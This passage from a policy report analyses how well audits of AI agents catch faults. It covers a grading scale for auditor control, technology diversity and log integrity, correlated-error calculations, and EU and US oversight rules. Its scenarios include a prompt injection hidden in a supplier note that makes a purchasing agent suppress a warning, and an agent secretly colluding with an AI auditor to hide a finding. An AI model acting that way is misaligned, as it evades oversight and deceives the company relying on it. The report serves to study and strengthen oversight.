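Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scale to an agent much like the furniture maker's, which reads purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags any that don't agree. They consider four faults: a supplier hides an instruction in a note that makes the agent suppress a warning; someone submits a duplicate invoice with altered payee details; an employee of the operator rewrites the log of warnings afterwards; or the agent secretly coordinates with an AI auditor to hide a finding.

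The weakest audit is a monthly report that the agent writes on its own checks, and it scores 0 for P, S and E. The agent can report a duplicate invoice only if it noticed one, and nothing in the report would reveal a rewritten log.

At a more typical company, an internal audit team runs a second agent over the same invoices. This agent uses the same model family and tools as the first and reads the provider's logs. The audit scores 1 for P, 0 for S and 1 for E, so its overall grade is still 0. A hidden instruction that fooled the first agent will probably fool the second, and an operator who edits the logs will deceive both the second agent and the audit team.

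In the strongest audit in the example, an outside firm uses another supplier's model and an ordinary rule-based program that compares each order, invoice and delivery. The purchasing agent runs under attestation and sends its records to a witnessed log. The scores are 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2. The program catches the duplicate invoice every time, and the log's hashes expose any rewriting. A hidden instruction would have to work on two unrelated models. The audit would reach grade 3 with the same technology if someone other than the company appointed and paid the firm.

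Nobody built or attacked these three systems. The comparison is an argument about their design, and Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the percentages they attach to it.

### How an internal audit ends up finding 5.9%

The calculation uses an idea from reliability engineering. Two safety valves from one factory may share a defect, so the second valve adds less protection than it would if they failed independently. The beta factor is the proportion of failures that have a shared cause. Software has the same problem. In 1986 Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

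Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the purchasing agent and the second agent each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. They also assume that an internal team tells its boss about 60% of the faults its agent catches.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both agents miss a fault for a shared reason | 0.90 × 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Chance that one agent misses a fault when there is no shared reason (q) | (0.10 − 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.09) = 0.01 ÷ 0.91 | 0.011 |
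| Chance that both agents miss a fault for any reason | 0.09 + 0.91 × q² | 0.0901 |
| Proportion of the first agent's misses that the second also misses | 0.0901 ÷ 0.10 | 90.1% |
| Proportion that the second agent catches | 100% − 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Proportion that the team reports | 0.60 × 9.9% | 5.9% |

If the purchasing agent missed 1,000 faults, the second agent would miss 900 of them for the same reason. It would catch about 99 of the other 100, and the team would report 59 of those.

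The 5.9% figure applies only to hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. The team would find no rewritten logs or secret coordination, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that detecting either requires records nobody can alter unnoticed. The average across the four faults is 3.0%. The worst case, zero, matters more if an attacker can choose which fault to cause.

The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors would find on their own. An accountant who phoned the timber yard about its new bank details would uncover the fraud no matter which model the second agent used.

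### An outside firm or different technology

Ghanem and Al-Bander repeat the calculation for other set-ups. They assume that an outside firm reports 90% of what it catches and that an auditor appointed by a third party reports everything it catches. They also assume that the proportion of shared misses falls from 90% at S grade 0 to 70%, 46% and 5% at the higher grades. At these grades, a second reviewer catches 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%, respectively, of the faults that the agent missed.

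| Set-up | P, S, E | Overall grade | Average over four faults | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor, different technology, provider's logs only | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
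| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed auditor, different technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The outside firm with the agent's own model family gets 8.9% in the worst case (90% of 9.9%). An internal team with different technology and attested records gets 51.6% (60% of 85.9%), nearly six times as much. On these assumptions, a company may get less from spending its whole audit budget on a well-known outside firm than from buying its own staff a different model and better records.

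The regulator's auditor with only the provider's logs would find 85.9% of the hidden instructions and every duplicate invoice. In the worst case it would find none of them, because the operator could rewrite the log to remove the evidence. If a government appointed such an auditor without securing the evidence, even an honest and capable auditor could be reading false records.

### More reviewers, different reviewers

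The company can add more reviewers to make up for a weak second one, but this helps less the more strongly their mistakes are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then n reviewers are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6. Adding more can't raise this above 1 ÷ ρ, which is two here. The assumptions behind the 5.9% figure imply a correlation of about 0.89, at which ten agents are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

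Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine leading models from seven families were as judges. The models judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs related to each other, and a hundred people had also judged each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas a majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven. People also disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

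Ghanem and Al-Bander took the 46% for S grade 2 from this study, after rounding the panel's worth to two judges. With Kohli's unrounded figures, the same method gives about 42%. A much larger uncertainty comes from applying a result about ambiguous sentences to audits of payments, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call "indicative, not established".

Even accurate error correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how often a whole panel will fail together. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models Chen tested were wrong together 5.2% of the time, about two and a half times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted, though that result rests on only 17 problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander had calculated that a panel of models from different suppliers would always miss 4.6% of faults, however large it grew.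 Taiko Toeda, who replicated their work, pointed out that the same correlation is consistent with any minimum from zero to 4.6%. To narrow that range, someone would have to test panels of at least three models.

Using a different model family may also help less than the S grades suggest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) paired 15 openly available models and compared their verdicts on the same true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. When the two models came from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

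The correlation matters less than it seems because shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. Suppose the payment agent misses 10% of forged invoices. An auditor from the same family that misses only 5%, with an error correlation of 0.5, would catch about 62% of the forgeries the agent missed. An auditor from another family that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.3, would catch about 44%. Ghanem and Al-Bander give every reviewer the same miss rate, so the worse auditor would score higher on their scale.

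Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a larger benefit but couldn't determine its source. Claude wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talks, then planted 150 errors in them. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper Google model scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

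A model cannot recognise some faults unless it has been given the rule they break. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested four models from three families on five programming bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with knowledge of the business. Without a written specification, the models caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the bug and the model. This supports the fixed checks at S grade 3. A short program that checks payments against the furniture maker's limit will catch every payment above it, however persuasive the invoice. But the program and the agent will both be wrong if they read the same incomplete data, or if the people who set them up misunderstood the limit in the same way.

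### If the assumptions are wrong

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the miss rates, shared proportions and reporting rates themselves, except for the figure adapted from Kohli. They say nobody should quote the results as detection rates for a real system. When they varied the shared proportion from 80% to 95% and the internal team's reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

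The zeros are more reliable than the other figures because they don't depend on the percentages anyone assumes. If the operator rewrites a log without leaving a trace in it, neither a better model nor a more independent auditor will find the change in that log. An auditor could still learn of the change from another source, such as a bank statement.

Different technology also keeps its advantage over shared technology within the calculation. The 5% for S grade 3 is generous, because a fixed check of invoices does nothing about hidden instructions. When Ghanem and Al-Bander replaced it with 46% for the faults that fixed checks don't cover, the result for the internal team with different technology fell from 51.6% to 30.6% in the worst case. That is still more than three times the result for the outside firm with the agent's model family. However, the ranking of the set-ups no longer holds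 if the differences between the S grades are half as large as they assumed.

The reporting rates are the most doubtful inputs. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected reported fewer than one in eight of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit, though some auditors had probably skipped the measurements. If a hired AI auditor reported its findings at that rate, the share of faults reported by the outside firm with different technology and attested records would fall from 77.3% to about 10% in the worst case. Who appoints the auditor would then matter far more than Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures imply.

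They also leave out false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score, even though the furniture maker would have to investigate all of them. For a real audit tool, their protocol therefore requires the auditor to report its false-alarm rate alongside its detection rate, where these have been measured.

### Whether the lowest grade should decide

The case for taking the lowest grade is that a single weakness is enough to let someone cheat. An operator who controls the auditor can dictate its opinion, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support any story. An average would let a high grade on one point hide a zero on another. If a regulator appointed the auditor, but the auditor ran the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, the audit would score 3, 0 and 0. Its average would be 1, although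 it would be nearly worthless.

But the rule treats a 2 for control as about as good as a 2 for technology or evidence, and nothing in the scale ensures this. Splitting one of the P levels in two would change the overall grade of some audits, even if the auditors worked exactly as before.

In the calculation, the rule sometimes gives a less effective audit a higher grade. The internal team with different technology has an overall grade of 1 and finds 51.6% of faults in the worst case, while the suggested minimum for high-risk systems has a grade of 2 and finds 45.8%. A regulator that enforced the minimum would reject the more effective audit. Audits with a grade of 1 find between 0% and 51.6% of faults in the worst case, so a buyer who sees only the overall grade learns little about them.

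Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the lowest-grade rule against alternatives on all 64 combinations of grades. After they converted the grades and the worst-case results to a common scale, the lowest grade overstated an audit's value in 27% of combinations, and the average did so in 92%. Multiplying the three grades together overstated it in 16%, but understated it more often. Multiplication also ranked the audits slightly more accurately. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade mainly because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest. They want auditors to publish all three grades with it.

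That makes the scale more useful for finding faults in an audit than for setting a pass mark. If an audit has grades of 1, 1 and 1, a more independent auditor or a different model doesn't improve the worst case until the evidence improves. Raising the evidence to grade 2 lifts the worst case from zero to 17.4%. Raising it to grade 3 adds nothing against these four faults, because attestation guards against a different fault, in which the provider invents records before signing them. For a buyer who fears invented records, every audit below grade 3 for evidence has a worst case of zero, including the suggested minimum for high-risk systems.

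### Genuine but incomplete records

The evidence grade covers a record's integrity (whether anyone could have altered it unnoticed), but not what the record leaves out. Suppose the operator's software stores only the first page of each email, hashes that page, signs the hash and sends it to a witnessed log. Every check succeeds, even though the record is missing the instruction the fraudster hid on page two.

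Ghanem and Al-Bander report a case from Certisyn, a company that keeps verifiable records of public web pages. Its software stopped reading each page after 8,388,608 bytes. In a register of 3,413 addresses, the company had to exclude 82 because it might have recorded only part of the page. The signatures on partial records would still have been valid. The short video that Cruise gave the San Francisco police was likewise genuine but incomplete.

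AI reviewers are a poor defence against omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing sentences and others by deleting them. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the AI reviews mentioned that some might be unreported.

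Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a statement of scope to every record that an opinion depends on. The statement covers whether the system finished recording, what set of events the record was drawn from, and what the record excludes and why. A record without such a statement can support conclusions only about what it contains. They keep the statement separate from the E grade because a record's completeness doesn't determine how easily it can be altered.

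A statement of scope can be false, so someone needs to compare it with another source. For the furniture maker's agent, the statement of scope might read "all 412 payments in March, none excluded". If the bank's statement shows 415, the auditor knows three are missing and can ask for them by date and amount.

### Impartiality rules for AI certifiers

The main international standard for AI certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, mostly covers competence and matters already in the P scale, and barely covers shared technology or altered evidence. Published in July 2025, it sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, says that hundreds of UK firms offer to check AI systems and that many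 of these services come from AI developers, which raises doubts about their independence.

According to NABCB's *F 456 Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, the standard forbids certifiers from providing company-specific advice to clients as a consultancy service. Before an audit, a certifier may examine the client only to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. These rules prevent a certifier from approving controls it designed, which is known in the accountants' code as the self-review threat.

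These rules don't stop the client from choosing and paying the certifier. The general standard, as summarised in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016), requires that commercial and financial pressures not compromise impartiality. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, acknowledges in its guidance that clients who pay for certification are a potential threat to impartiality, and gives the example of a certifier with a single client. A certifier that follows all these rules still scores only 2 for P.

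Ghanem and Al-Bander say that ISO/IEC 42006 does not address S and E. A certifier could therefore comply while using its client's model to read logs that the client can edit. The published contents list for ISO/IEC 42006 suggests different priorities. About 14 of the standard's 31 numbered pages cover how long an audit should take and how to calculate it, and about one covers impartiality requirements beyond those in the general standard.

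Similar gaps appear elsewhere. A British government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testing by people independent of the AI project team, but doesn't say whether the testers may use the same model as the system they test. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. An accountant who checks invoices with AI from the same model family that drafted them would score 0 for S.

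Certifiers could print all three grades on their certificates now, without a new edition of the standard. But a certifier that published a 0 for shared technology might lose clients to a competitor that published nothing, so buyers, insurers or regulators would have to ask every certifier for the grades. Someone other than the certifier should also assign them. Certisyn graded its own records service 2 for both P and E, and its author conceded that a company's grade for itself is a claim with a P grade of 0.

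## The European Union: what providers keep and what outsiders check

Certification to an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs, assessments, incident reports and withdrawals for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It assigns most of this work to the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. The provider of a rented agent is usually also its operator.

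Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or because it is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. AI agents have no category of their own, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that it would impose no duties for 85% of AI systems.

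The furniture maker's payment agent isn't on the list, so the duties for high-risk systems wouldn't have helped with the false invoice. But if the company also rents an agent that sorts job applications, that agent's provider will have to keep logs, assess the system and report serious incidents, because hiring is on the list.

### Most duties start in December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. That July the EU postponed them, because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets the new dates.

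| Duty or power | Articles | Formal start | Practical start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and keeping logs | 12, 19, 26 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | The same |
| Assessment before sale | 43 | 2 August 2026 | With the logging duties |
| Reporting and investigating serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 | With the logging duties |
| Provider's duty to fix, withdraw or disable a system | 20 | With the logging duties | The same |
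| National authorities' power to order withdrawal | 79 | 2 August 2026 | Limited until the high-risk rules start |
| Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | 93 | 2 August 2026 | The same |

Published sources give different start dates for the duty to report incidents. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act, gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. Both answers have a basis in the text. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter but not the article on incidents, which is in the ninth. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define them. A provider therefore has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027 at the earliest.

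Systems already on sale before the deadline are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and a single unit sold before then exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without the required logs. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, so the exemption will matter less for fast-changing agents than for software inside machines. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

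### Logs without protection against their owner

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and letting the deployer supervise it. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

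The hiring agent's provider gets no such list and must decide which events are relevant. It might record each applicant's score but not the text the agent read or the instructions it followed. If a rejected applicant later alleged discrimination, the log would show the rejection but not the reason for it.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, reproduces the rules on storing logs in a guide for companies. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires.

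Six months is an improvement on the 30 days that some AI companies store conversations by default, and it would have covered the seven weeks the furniture maker took to discover the fraud. But bias in hiring may take longer to notice, because it shows only across many applicants. The duty also covers only logs "under their control", so if the provider hosts the agent and holds the only log, the furniture maker has nothing to keep and no general right to a copy. The provider's instructions must explain any mechanism that lets customers collect and store logs themselves, so a customer can ask for such a mechanism before signing.

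Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. AESIA's non-binding guide lists integrity as a principle of good record-keeping and defines it as accurate and complete records "without unauthorized changes". That covers edits by an intruder but not by the provider, which can authorise its own changes. The Act's cybersecurity article has the same limitation, since it addresses attacks by unauthorised third parties.

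A provider could therefore comply with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. On the scale in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, such a log scores 1 out of 3 for evidence. In December 2025 AESIA listed two draft technical standards on logging. Either could still improve on this by requiring providers to regularly send a hash of the log to an outside witness. The postponement leaves time to add this requirement, which would be much cheaper than moving the logs to another company.

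### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, the provider does this assessment itself in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, so no outsider has to examine the hiring agent before it goes on sale. The provider checks its own quality controls and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

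The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. If no official technical standards exist, or the provider hasn't fully applied them, a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a national government) must examine the provider's quality controls and documents. A provider that has fully applied the standards may assess itself instead. Publishing the standards will therefore reduce the number of outside assessments. That may be reasonable where a standard leaves little room for judgment, but it also removes the outside assessor, who is most likely to notice that a provider has misread the standard.

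Providers of biometric systems may choose any notified body, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, a public supervisor acts as the notified body. This stricter rule takes the choice away from the provider, but one part of the state may then be checking a system that another part wants to use.

AI inside regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the product's own law. If a medical device already needs a notified body, the same assessment will cover its AI. The amendment clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require an outside assessor. A manufacturer that could previously assess itself by following official standards may still do so if it also follows standards that cover the AI requirements.

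There are practical reasons for so much self-assessment. Notified bodies with AI expertise are scarce, and requiring outside assessment would delay harmless systems along with dangerous ones. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well it has worked, the Commission will need evidence beyond the providers' declarations. Repeating a random sample of providers' tests, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, would supply it.

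Some providers also decide whether the rules apply to them. A system used for an Annex III purpose is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The provider documents this judgment and registers the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the document, but the amendment cut the information that providers must register, so outsiders have less information for deciding which judgments to question.

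### The provider reports and investigates

When a high-risk system causes serious harm, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

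These deadlines are demanding, but whether they apply depends on the provider's own judgment about what caused the harm. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to serious harm, which includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hiring agent rejects nearly every applicant over 50 and the provider concludes that the furniture maker's job description was to blame, the provider may decide that no serious incident occurred and report nothing. Cruise had to report its San Francisco crash whatever it thought the cause was, because the American order covers any crash that meets certain physical conditions. A similar trigger for AI, such as a fixed gap in rejection rates between age groups, would give the provider less discretion over whether to report.

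After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must cooperate with the authorities and inform them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This rule addresses the danger that arose when a Tesla technician apparently switched on the crashed car's computer. But the provider only has to notify the authority, not get its permission, and the article doesn't require it to save the old version. It could tell the authority on Monday that it was retraining the hiring agent and replace the model on Tuesday. An investigator who arrived a month later could read about the fault but couldn't reproduce it. Providers have good reason to act fast, because the faulty agent is still rejecting people. Saving a sealed copy of the old version before the repair would preserve the evidence and still protect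 applicants.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It can demand the logs, the technical documents and, under stricter conditions, the source code, so it doesn't have to accept the provider's explanation. But the Act creates no separate body like the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate incidents and publish their causes, so an authority that allowed a system to stay on sale after an earlier complaint might have to examine its own decision.

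The Act required the Commission to issue guidance for companies on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a first draft eight weeks later (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the draft doesn't cover a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable of the models that can serve many purposes. Since August 2025, these providers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

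The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a separate law, does more for people who are injured. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. Tesla, by contrast, only had to pay its opponents' costs for failing to find its crash data. The directive compensates only individuals, so a bereaved family could use it but the furniture maker couldn't.

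### Who can order a system off the market

The Act divides revocation among more parties than any other function. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it, who work for the deployer, can halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The furniture maker could therefore stop the hiring agent without relying on the provider. If the furniture maker has reason to think the agent presents a risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

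Article 20 requires the provider itself to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to believe that the system breaks the Act. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have, which must be returned, taken out of service or disabled. The provider judges whether it has reason to act, and it can postpone acting on an unwelcome alert as easily here as in the false-invoice case.

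National authorities can overrule that judgment. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, at most 15 working days away. If the company doesn't act, the authority itself can ban or withdraw the system. This power has limited use until the high-risk rules start, because few rules apply before then apart from the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency duties.

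This process suits a system that is unsafe by design. It is far too slow to stop an agent that is already causing harm, because the authority must first evaluate the system and the company may then have up to three weeks to act. Authorities also cannot shut the system off themselves, so they depend on the provider to close the accounts or withdraw the version.

The Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks in which the provider offers commitments. The provider therefore no longer decides alone whether a hosted model stays available in Europe. The power doesn't protect customers from an unwanted cutoff like Windsurf's, because it doesn't oblige a provider to continue a service.

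### Auditors whom the AI Office appoints

The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or a company in the same group also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products and some public uses. The second is AI systems that are, or are built into, one of the largest online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise an agent that a small firm builds on another company's model.

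Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records, seal them during an inspection and question staff. The office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. A company that resists an investigation risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

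These are the Act's strongest checks on company control of records, and the company doesn't choose the auditor. The office can recover its costs from the company only if the company has not complied, which gives the office a small financial incentive to find non-compliance. But companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office's order to keep data resembles the one a New York court gave OpenAI in the copyright case, except that the office doesn't need a lawsuit. The order can cover only what the office needs to enforce the Act. The Act imposes few duties for ordinary chatbots, so the office might have no grounds to order that a dead user's conversations be kept. The office may also use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a family suing over a death couldn't count on seeing it.

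The AI Office also does not have to use these powers. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The amendment requires the office to have adequate resources, but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget process.

When a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the amendment moves the choice of assessor to the Commission. The Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work immediately if it performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. Gujarat has had much the same arrangement since 2015. In the EU, the arrangement will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones, because providers in the other Annex III areas assess their own systems.

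### Outside evaluators for the largest models

General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment. The providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They can show they do this by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

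That chapter commits companies to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already passed a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code. It also needs none if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

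Both exceptions have sensible purposes. Repeating every test for a slightly smaller version of an approved model would waste scarce expertise, and a company shouldn't have to hire incompetent evaluators to satisfy a rule. But the first exception depends on a comparison the company makes itself, and the company can influence the second through the fee, timetable and access it offers evaluators. If it offered them two weeks and a modest budget to test a new model, it might attract nobody suitable.

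The company must explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator or why it chose the one it did. The office can then challenge a weak explanation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the underlying duties. The code also commits companies not to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test. These protections are useful to honest evaluators, but companies still choose their evaluators, and the code has no licensing scheme like the one a US bill proposes.

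### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU has gone further with social media, online shops and search engines. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including its yearly assessment of the risks its service creates, and any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. The company must give auditors access to its data and premises and may not obstruct or unduly influence them. The first 19 services came under these rules in 2023 and began publishing their audits in late 2024.

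The law limits three kinds of conflict:

| Threat to independence | Rule in Article 37 | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Other paid work | The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before the audit and 12 months after it | Unrelated work, such as tax advice |
| Familiarity | No auditor may audit the same company under the article for more than ten consecutive years | Ten audits in a row |
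| Fees | The fee may not depend on the result | A fee that the company negotiates and pays |

A platform still chooses its auditor, so the auditor would score 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest, and Article 37 allows more than three times as long. Rotation probably does little while the next client can also pick a lenient auditor. But the comparison isn't exact, because platforms must publish their audits and large accounting firms have more reputation to lose than a small pollution laboratory in Surat.

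Outsiders can check the published audit reports. Auditors reach a conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must recommend changes where it isn't positive. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails on a minor reporting duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails on the protection of children, so readers have to compare the individual conclusions. Counting the duties passed can also mislead, because a platform can pass most of them and fail the most important one.

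No one is required to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. If an auditor reports that a platform removes illegal posts promptly, an outsider can read how the auditor reached that conclusion but may not be able to measure the same posts again. The Commission can investigate the platform, and researchers approved by national regulators can request some of its data. Either could provide the kind of second measurement that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, if somebody regularly used it to check the audits.

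These audits now matter for AI as well, because the recitals of the 2026 amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, make a platform's risk assessment and audit the starting point for assessing any AI system that is part of it. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This condition protects a company from having evidence it provided for one purpose used for another without its consent. It also lets the company keep an unpublished finding about its AI from the officials best placed to understand it.

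Taking the choice of auditor away from platforms wouldn't require much new administration. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The EU could raise that limit and use the proceeds to pay for assigned auditors and repeat tests like those in the Gujarat experiment.

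## The United States: plans for outside auditors of AI developers

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to hire outside auditors, whereas the European Union requires its largest online platforms to do so. In 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed licensing such auditors, and several states passed laws about them. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, long enough for researchers to check whether employers comply.

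The two federal plans apply to developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually also operate their own chatbots or agents. A small firm that rents out a payment agent built on another company's model has no duties under either plan, so neither would have helped with the false invoice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord asked each company for four layers of control but set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model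 safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
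| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

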